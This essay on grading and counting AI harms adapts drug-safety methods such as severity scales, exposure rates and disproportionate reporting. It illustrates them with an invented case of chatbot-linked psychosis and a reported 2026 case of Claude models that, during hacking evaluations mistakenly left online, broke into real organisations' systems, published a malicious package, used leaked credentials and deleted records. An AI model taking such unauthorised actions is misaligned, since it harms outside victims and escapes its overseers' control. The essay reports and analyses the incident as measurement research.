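Even a good rule for grouping incidents misses harms that don't occur as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. They convert OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users into about 500,000 people a week. A regulator that treated this as an incident would be on constant alert, but it might never be alerted if it waited for a separate incident.

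The proposed solution comes from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Developers would first have to agree on definitions. OpenAI counts users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic has counted conversations with the potential to "disempower" the user, so nobody can add or compare the two figures. The companies would then have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.

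Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 70,000 of them (0.07%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share rises to 0.08%, the number rises to 80,000. Chance would usually move the number by only a few hundred, so something must have changed, such as the model, the users or the software that detects the signs. If the chatbot instead gains 20 million users and the share stays at 0.07%, the number rises to 84,000 even though the risk to each user is unchanged.

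A product that has harmed people at a steady rate since its launch will never set off a trigger based only on change. Gomez and colleagues also propose fixed thresholds for particular harms, which would help, provided the developer doesn't choose them. They acknowledge that AI incident records are still too few for reliable baselines, and that private companies own most of the useful data.

### Adding up grades

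A regulator who wants to compare two products may be tempted to add up the grades of their incidents. But grades are ordered labels. Level 4 is worse than level 3, and level 3 is worse than level 2, but the labels don't tell anyone how much worse. Two invented sets of five incidents show why this matters:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Five at level 3 | One at level 4, four at level 2 |
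| Total if levels 1 to 4 count as 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Total if they count as 1, 3, 10 and 50 | 50 | 62 |

Product A looks worse with the first set of weights and product B with the second. If *w*₂, *w*₃ and *w*₄ are the weights for levels 2 to 4, B is worse when *w*₄ + 4*w*₂ > 5*w*₃, which is the same as:

*w*₄ − *w*₃ > 4(*w*₃ − *w*₂)

B is worse if the step from level 3 to level 4 is more than four times as large as the step from level 2 to level 3. Whether it is that large is a value judgment that careful grading can't settle. The ranking doesn't depend on this judgment only if, for every level, the same product has at least as many incidents at or above that level as the other. Any weights that rise with severity then give the same order, apart from possible ties if the counts are equal.

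An average grade can make one patient look better off than another, even when that patient had more events at every grade. Razaee, Amini and colleagues (2020), in *On the properties of the toxicity index and its statistical efficiency*, compare a patient who has two grade 2 events and six grade 1 events with one who has one grade 2 event and two grade 1 events. The first patient has the lower average (1.25 against 1.33) because the extra mild events pull it down.

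Some researchers recommend the toxicity index, which ranks patients by their most severe events and uses milder ones to break ties. To calculate it, they sort a patient's grades from highest to lowest, divide each grade after the first by the product of (1 + grade) for all the grades before it, and add the results. A patient with grades 3, 2 and 2 scores 3 + 2/4 + 2/(4 × 3), or about 3.67. A patient with only grade 2 events scores below 3 however many there are, so a single grade 3 event always ranks higher. This rule can be sensible for comparing patients in a trial, but it would rank a million level 2 deepfakes below one level 3 incident. The index also relies on a given grade being equally bad for every type of event, and the MIT scale doesn't guarantee that.

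### Severity weights in practice

The weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 come from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applied them to 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. It rated 33 negligible, 39 minor and three substantial. None was severe, so the weight of 50 was never used. The number of incidents per month showed no clear trend between 2014 and 2025. The weighted total seemed to rise slightly, but this could be chance (p = 0.078).

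The grades are a bigger problem than the weights. They came from a field that rates an incident's effect on national security, not how badly anyone was hurt. The three incidents graded substantial were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software, and a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. The 2018 Uber crash that killed a pedestrian was graded lower, so it counted for at most 3 points, while the allegations against Tesla counted for 10. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the field is a poor measure of physical harm and recommend a proper injury scale.

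Giudici and colleagues try to avoid choosing weights at all. They use a score called AIH, which takes only the order of the levels as input. But the formula spaces the levels evenly, and on the scale of 0 to 5 in their data it works out as:

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6

If every incident were rated 1, the score would be 0.25. Environmental harm, where nearly every direct rating is 1, scores 0.2499. AIH is therefore the average rating in another form, and it would rank product A as worse than product B for the same reason the equal weights did.

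Giudici and colleagues' concentration indices come from Lorenz zonoids, a way of measuring inequality in several variables at once, and ignore the order of the severity levels. The main index would be 0.462 if every rating in a category were "catastrophic", but also if every rating were "negligible", which is why environmental harm has the highest value of the ten categories, at 0.461. They caution that a high value doesn't mean greater severity.

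For most decisions, it would be better to publish the number of incidents at each level. Anyone who needs a single score can then choose weights, explain them and check whether other reasonable weights change the ranking.

### Why a count of reports isn't a rate

The number of reports about an AI system depends on how much people use it, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. If reports double, any of these could have doubled. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how much the system was used (the exposure denominator) and that they are counting nearly all the harmful events.

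California has both for autonomous vehicles. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and state each year how many miles their cars drove. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four vehicle incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions to the state. The two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12.

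The numbers of reported and actual incidents sometimes moved in opposite directions. After Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero. But the average number of vehicle incidents in the database was slightly higher over the next six months than over the previous six, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. A regulator who had only the database might have concluded that the suspension did no good.

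A denominator helps only if it covers the same activity as the events counted. Abraham and colleagues divide 39 incidents from the database by 23.4 million autonomous miles and get 1.67 incidents per million miles, not far from the US figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the miles are all from California, whereas the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software faults. The database also misses collisions that no journalist covered. Some of these errors raise the rate and others lower it, so its similarity to the human rate tells us very little. Abraham and colleagues also urge caution about the comparison. Dividing California's mandatory collision reports by California's miles would give a much sounder rate.

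Most AI systems have no equivalent of miles. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues use the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers gave eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. Stars give some indication of interest in the tools, but they don't measure how many fakes people make, since one person with a single tool can make ten thousand. Chatbot companies could measure use much better, because they know how many people use each version and for how long.

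### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators also receive many reports without knowing how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. They therefore look for *disproportionate reporting*, which means that an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. In an invented example, a regulator has these reports:

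| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about drug X and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives the *proportional reporting ratio*, which is 4. The *reporting odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares. Here it is (20/980) / (500/99,500), or about 4.1. One widely used rule flags a drug for review if the proportional ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a chi-squared test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance.

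Assessors use a flag to decide which case reports to read first. It doesn't show that the drug caused the liver failure or measure how often liver failure occurs, since the 20 patients could be among 10,000 people who took the drug or 10 million. Publicity can also produce a flag by prompting doctors to report a particular event.

Reports about one notorious drug can hide problems with others. If the regulator receives another 3,000 reports about drug Y, and half of them are about liver failure, the share of liver failure reports for all drugs other than X rises to 1.9%. The ratio for drug X falls from 4 to about 1, although nothing about drug X has changed. The regulator can find the problem by repeating the calculation without drug Y. This would matter for AI because a few famous products attract much of the attention.

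The choice of comparison group also matters. Suppose 40 of 800 reports about one companion chatbot mention psychosis, compared with 60 of 6,000 reports about all other AI systems. The ratio is 5, but the other systems include driverless cars and hiring software, which people don't have long conversations with. If all 60 of those cases come from 1,500 reports about other chatbots, the ratio against chatbots alone is only 1.25.

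An AI version would need one pool of reports covering many developers, with standard names for products and events. It would need a way to merge duplicates, since the AI Incident Database had 565 reports for 75 vehicle incidents. It would also need many reports of ordinary problems as a baseline for comparison. News-based databases contain few such reports, so a ratio calculated from their data would mostly reflect what editors consider newsworthy.

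Dates would help assessors check whether the harm followed the use of the system, and how soon. In *Neurological adverse events associated with oxaliplatin*, patients developed peripheral neuropathy after a median of 28 days. But even drug reports often lack usable dates, which *Haematological toxicity associated with antineoplastic drugs* found in only 42.5% of 347,248 US reports. A report about a chatbot should also identify the model version. Few users know which version they used, so the developer would usually have to supply it.

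## What would a graded record look like for two AI events?

A record of an AI event could have eight fields: event term, realised severity, potential severity, causality, seriousness, expectedness, exposure and quality of evidence. The form filled in here for two events is an illustration built from existing parts, not an established standard. Most of the fields come from drug trials, but potential severity comes from AI evaluations and the study of medical errors. The causality field also records what part the AI played.

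### The woman with psychosis

Suppose the woman in the invented case from the opening had never had a psychiatric illness, the hospital's drug test was negative, and she had been sleeping about three hours a night. The developer has handed over the complete chat log. It shows that she first mentioned the messages from her dead relative in the second week, and that the chatbot agreed with her on most nights after that. She never wrote about wanting to die or to hurt anyone.

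| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event term | Psychosis (CTCAE version 6.0) |
| Realised severity | Grade 4: she needed to be in hospital |
| Potential severity | Grade 5 (death), unlikely |
| Causality | Possible contributor: the chatbot may have strengthened the belief, but lost sleep or a psychotic illness that was already starting could also explain it |
| Seriousness | Serious: hospital stay |
| Expectedness | Unexpected: the system card mentions agreement with false beliefs but no harm to users |
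| Exposure | About five hours a night for five weeks, on one model version; the developer knows how many other people used it |
| Evidence quality | Good for the admission and the conversations, poor for when the illness began |

The grade is higher than the CTCAE's general wording suggests. That wording puts a hospital stay at grade 3, but the National Cancer Institute's entry for psychosis puts it at grade 4, alongside life-threatening consequences and threats of harm to oneself or others. The entries for delusions, hallucinations, mania and depression also put it at grade 4, while those for anxiety and delirium keep it at grade 3. Two women who each spent nine days in hospital, one with psychosis and one with severe anxiety, could therefore get different grades.

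The CTCAE lists "new onset" as a condition for grade 3 psychosis, so a first episode can't be grade 1 or 2, however mild it is. Another grade 3 condition, "hospitalization not indicated", is harder to apply. Semicolons in the CTCAE mean "or", so on a literal reading anyone with psychosis who can safely stay at home would qualify for grade 3, and grades 1 and 2 would be empty. The phrase is presumably meant to mark the upper limit of grade 3, and an AI version of the criteria should keep such limits separate from the conditions.

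Changing one part of the story at a time shows which facts affect the grade and which affect only the causality rating:

| What changes | Grade | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Her doctors decide she can recover at home | 3 | Same |
| She needs a hospital bed, but none is free | 4 | Same |
| She stays for two days instead of nine | 4 | Same |
| She kills herself because of the delusion | 5 | Same, unless the log shows what led to it |
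| The drug test finds a stimulant | 4 | Weaker |
| The chatbot kept telling her that the messages weren't real | 4 | Much weaker |
| Her diary describes the messages before she first used the chatbot | 4 | Weaker for the start of the illness, but the chatbot could still have prolonged it |
| She has had psychosis before, and her symptoms are now moderate enough to treat at home | 2 | Weaker |

An earlier psychosis affects both ratings, because the event is then no longer "new onset" and has another possible explanation. Treatment at home could also change whether her event counts as serious, unless a doctor judged it serious on medical grounds.

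Raters could disagree about the event term even if they agreed about everything else. "Delusions" fits the woman as well as "psychosis" does, and both give grade 4. The CTCAE has no note requiring clinicians to choose between them, so one rater might record one event and another two. It also has no term for emotional dependence on a chatbot, so raters would have to record that under "Other, specify".

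### How researchers grade harm from talking

Psychotherapy also works mainly through conversation, and its researchers already separate severity from causality. In *How to Define, Find and Classify Side Effects in Psychotherapy* (2013), Michael Linden proposed a checklist of possible unwanted events, such as new symptoms, strained family relations or dependence on the therapist. The therapist rates how severe each event was and how closely it was related to the therapy, both on five-point scales. Linden counts an event caused by the therapy as a side effect only if the therapist did her job properly, and otherwise as malpractice.

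Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush (2018), in *Unwanted Events and Side Effects in Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, used the checklist to interview 100 therapists about one current patient each. At first, 74 couldn't think of any unwanted events. With the checklist, the 100 therapists reported 372 events in 98 patients. This is a good reason to ask about specific harms, whether or not the grades are reliable.

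The number of side effects depends heavily on the causal threshold. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues counted only "definitely related" events, which gave 57 side effects in 43 patients. If they had also counted events rated "rather" or "most probably" related, roughly as a drug company would, they would have counted about 153.

The therapists' ratings agreed fairly well with the interviewer's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.68 for severity and 0.84 for relation to the therapy. However, the interviewer heard about each event only from the therapist, so raters with separate sources would probably agree less.

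A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the UE-ATR Checklist* (Houben, Backus and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. The researchers expected Linden's checklist to make people consider more causes when therapy goes badly. They gave 104 clinicians and psychology students the story of a police officer whose therapy had stalled, and gave a randomly chosen 59 of them the checklist as well. Everyone then divided 100 points among five possible causes, including the therapist, the patient and the method. The researchers scored the answers with an index that is 1 if all the points go to one cause and 0.2 if they are spread evenly. The average was 0.362 with the checklist and 0.363 without it.

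Even so, 63% of those who had the checklist said it would be useful in practice. The experiment was an imperfect test because the participants had no training and six of the 59 didn't use the checklist. An even spread of blame also isn't necessarily more accurate. But the result shows that people can find a form useful even when it doesn't change their judgments.

A record also has to name the scale, because the same event can get a different number on another one. The top level of Linden's scale, level 5, covers both hospital stays and danger to life, and there is no level for death. The woman with psychosis would be at level 5 on his scale but grade 4 on the CTCAE.

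### What trials of therapy chatbots record

Researchers who test therapy chatbots mostly don't record harm this carefully. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots. None of the studies defined an adverse event, and only two described formal monitoring.

Those two studies counted different things. The trial of the Therabot chatbot reported inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event, and staff had to correct the chatbot 13 times. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, recorded adverse events in participants separately from faults in the chatbot's replies. They followed 160 adults for two weeks, half of them using a generative version of the chatbot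 Woebot, and found no adverse events that were serious or related to the product. They also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules set in advance, though one told a hungover user that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

On the illustrative form, that reply would have a potential severity but no realised severity unless somebody was harmed. Therabot's bad medical advice would be a near miss if staff corrected it in time. Counting it as an adverse event makes a closely supervised trial look more harmful than one where nobody reads the replies.

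A trial of a therapy app, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, came closer to drug-trial practice. Participants reported every health problem, whether or not they thought the app had caused it. The app group reported 190 events, which might have looked alarming without a control group, but about 37% of the app group and 38% of the control group reported at least one. Only one of the 190 reports mentioned the app negatively, because it hadn't relieved somebody's stress at work.

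Drug-trial definitions of seriousness need some changes for this kind of product. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, 83% of an expert panel agreed that birth defects were not a plausible result of a digital mental health product. Of the same panel, 94% wanted suicide attempts to count as serious even without a hospital stay, and 89% wanted the same for any harm that lasts more than six months. Under that last rule, the woman's psychosis would still count as serious if her doctors had treated her at home and she had been ill for most of a year.

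### Claude's intrusions into real systems

In the other event, which involved no patient, four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations between January and July 2026, during tests of how well they could hack. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a fuller assessment.

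| Model | What it did | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software | The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems; the model used one security company's leaked credentials to enter its live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | It reached a database with several hundred rows of data, downloaded user data and deleted records |
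| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems after its target shut down | It downloaded files and left a remote-control script, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | No detailed account yet; Anthropic's preliminary view is that this incident was no more severe than the others |

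The CTCAE has no terms for these incidents, so the record uses the MIT tracker's severity levels. The incidents can share a record because they have the same root cause, but each severity field has to identify the incident it describes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event term | Unauthorised access to outside systems by an AI agent |
| Realised severity | Privacy: level 2 for Opus 4.7, if each row of data is about one person, and unknown for Mythos 5. Financial loss: unknown. Physical harm: none reported |
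| Potential severity | Privacy: level 3 for Mythos 5 (a breach affecting up to 1 million people), likelihood unknown |
| Causality | Definite: the models carried out the intrusions, and the open connection was also a necessary cause |
| Seriousness | Not serious by the drug-trial definition; lawyers dispute whether the EU's reporting rules cover such tests |
| Expectedness | Unexpected: earlier system cards described the same kinds of behaviour, but in milder forms |
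| Exposure | Six runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic first searched, plus one found later |
| Evidence quality | Good for what the models did, because Anthropic has complete logs; poor for what the victims lost |

The incidents are severe enough to count as unexpected by the drug-trial standard. Anthropic concludes that they don't represent a new kind of misalignment, but that they are more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, one of which described a model searching for users' credentials.

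The exposure field is much less certain. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other cases as bad. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that doesn't mean the models were 3,000 times safer. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests with an open internet connection, which Anthropic hasn't published.

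Anthropic's judgment of the models' behaviour doesn't fit any of the eight fields. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination with other AI agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Drug safety has no field for recklessness because the question doesn't arise with drugs. Linden's distinction between side effects and malpractice is closer, because it covers how the treatment was carried out as well as what it did. An AI form probably needs a similar field, with a note of who made the judgment. Here Anthropic, the developer, made it, although the company has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

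### Medical anchors that don't fit a company

Some of the CTCAE's anchors have a rough equivalent for an intrusion. "Urgent intervention indicated" could mean that a company has to shut down a server or replace its passwords immediately. "Limiting self-care" could mean that it can't pay its staff or serve its customers. But hospitalization has no clear equivalent, and it is hard to say what would be life-threatening for a company. Bankruptcy is the obvious candidate, though a rich company could survive a breach that ruined thousands of its customers.

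The CTCAE's definition of a mild event would be misleading for AI harms. Grade 1 includes events that cause no symptoms and that a doctor notices only in a test. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations it first identified, and neither had noticed the intrusion. By analogy, their harm would be grade 1, but an unnoticed intrusion can be the most dangerous kind because nobody is trying to stop it.

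### Why one number isn't enough

The Mythos 5 incident shows how far apart realised and potential severity can be. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. If ordinary businesses had installed it instead, the model could have collected credentials for systems that hold the data of many thousands of people.

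It is hard to say how likely that was. The package had the name of software that didn't exist, so few people would have looked for it. Anthropic also doesn't say what was in the database the model entered. Level 3 is therefore a judgment, and another rater could defend level 2 or 4.

Suppose a rater has to give the four incidents one overall score. The rater could choose a 2, which fits the known damage but leaves out the danger, or a 3, which is also the score for a fraud that cost its victims $2 million. Even a 2 would be hard to interpret unless someone recorded whether it meant a small loss or a large one that was narrowly prevented.

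The two severities also matter for different decisions. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, when it found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents only the next day, so it based that decision on what could have happened. The affected organisations need to know what the models actually took or deleted.

Readers also can't tell from the records whether the intrusions were worse than the woman's psychosis, because her grade 4 and the company's level 2 come from different scales and the form gives no way to convert between them.

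### Testing the form

In a test, 12 raters could independently rate 60 past events, including psychiatric harm, fraud, intrusions and near misses. Six raters would give the first 30 events a single overall severity score from 1 to 5 and fill in the form for the other 30. The other six would do the reverse. Each event would then have six single scores and six completed forms, and no one would rate the same event both ways, so a rater's first rating of an event couldn't influence a second.

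Both methods need the same case files, the same training time and the same written anchors for severity. Otherwise the form could do better simply because its anchors were clearer. The cases should also be new to the people who wrote the form.

Researchers would calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the single score and for each field of the form. They should report agreement on whether any harm occurred separately from agreement on how severe it was. The MIT pilot's figure of 0.31 doesn't separate the two. Even if two raters matched on each of five fields 85% of the time, they would match on all five only 44% of the time, assuming their disagreements on different fields were unrelated.

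Comparing the decisions that follow from the ratings is therefore more useful. Before testing starts, a developer or regulator would write down what it will do at each level. For example, it might promise to pause a testing programme after any intrusion with a single score of 3 or more. If it used the form instead, it would pause when either realised or potential severity was 3 or more and the AI's involvement was at least possible. Under these rules, the tests would continue if a rater gave Anthropic's incidents a single score of 2, but would stop if the rater filled in the form as above.

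The researchers would count how often two raters' answers led to the same decision, and how often the form and the single score led to different decisions. They would also need a way to judge which decision was better. A separate panel could read the fullest available file on each case, including medical records or system logs, and decide what to do without seeing any of the ratings.

Several results would count against the form. The clearest would be if raters agreed no better on realised severity than on the single score, and their decisions were no more consistent and no closer to the panel's. Another would be if the form almost never changed a decision, say in fewer than three of the 60 cases, because it would then add work without any benefit. A third would be if agreement improved on realised severity but was so poor on potential severity that raters still disagreed about when to pause.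 The researchers should set these limits before they see any ratings, and they shouldn't count it in the form's favour if raters say it was useful.
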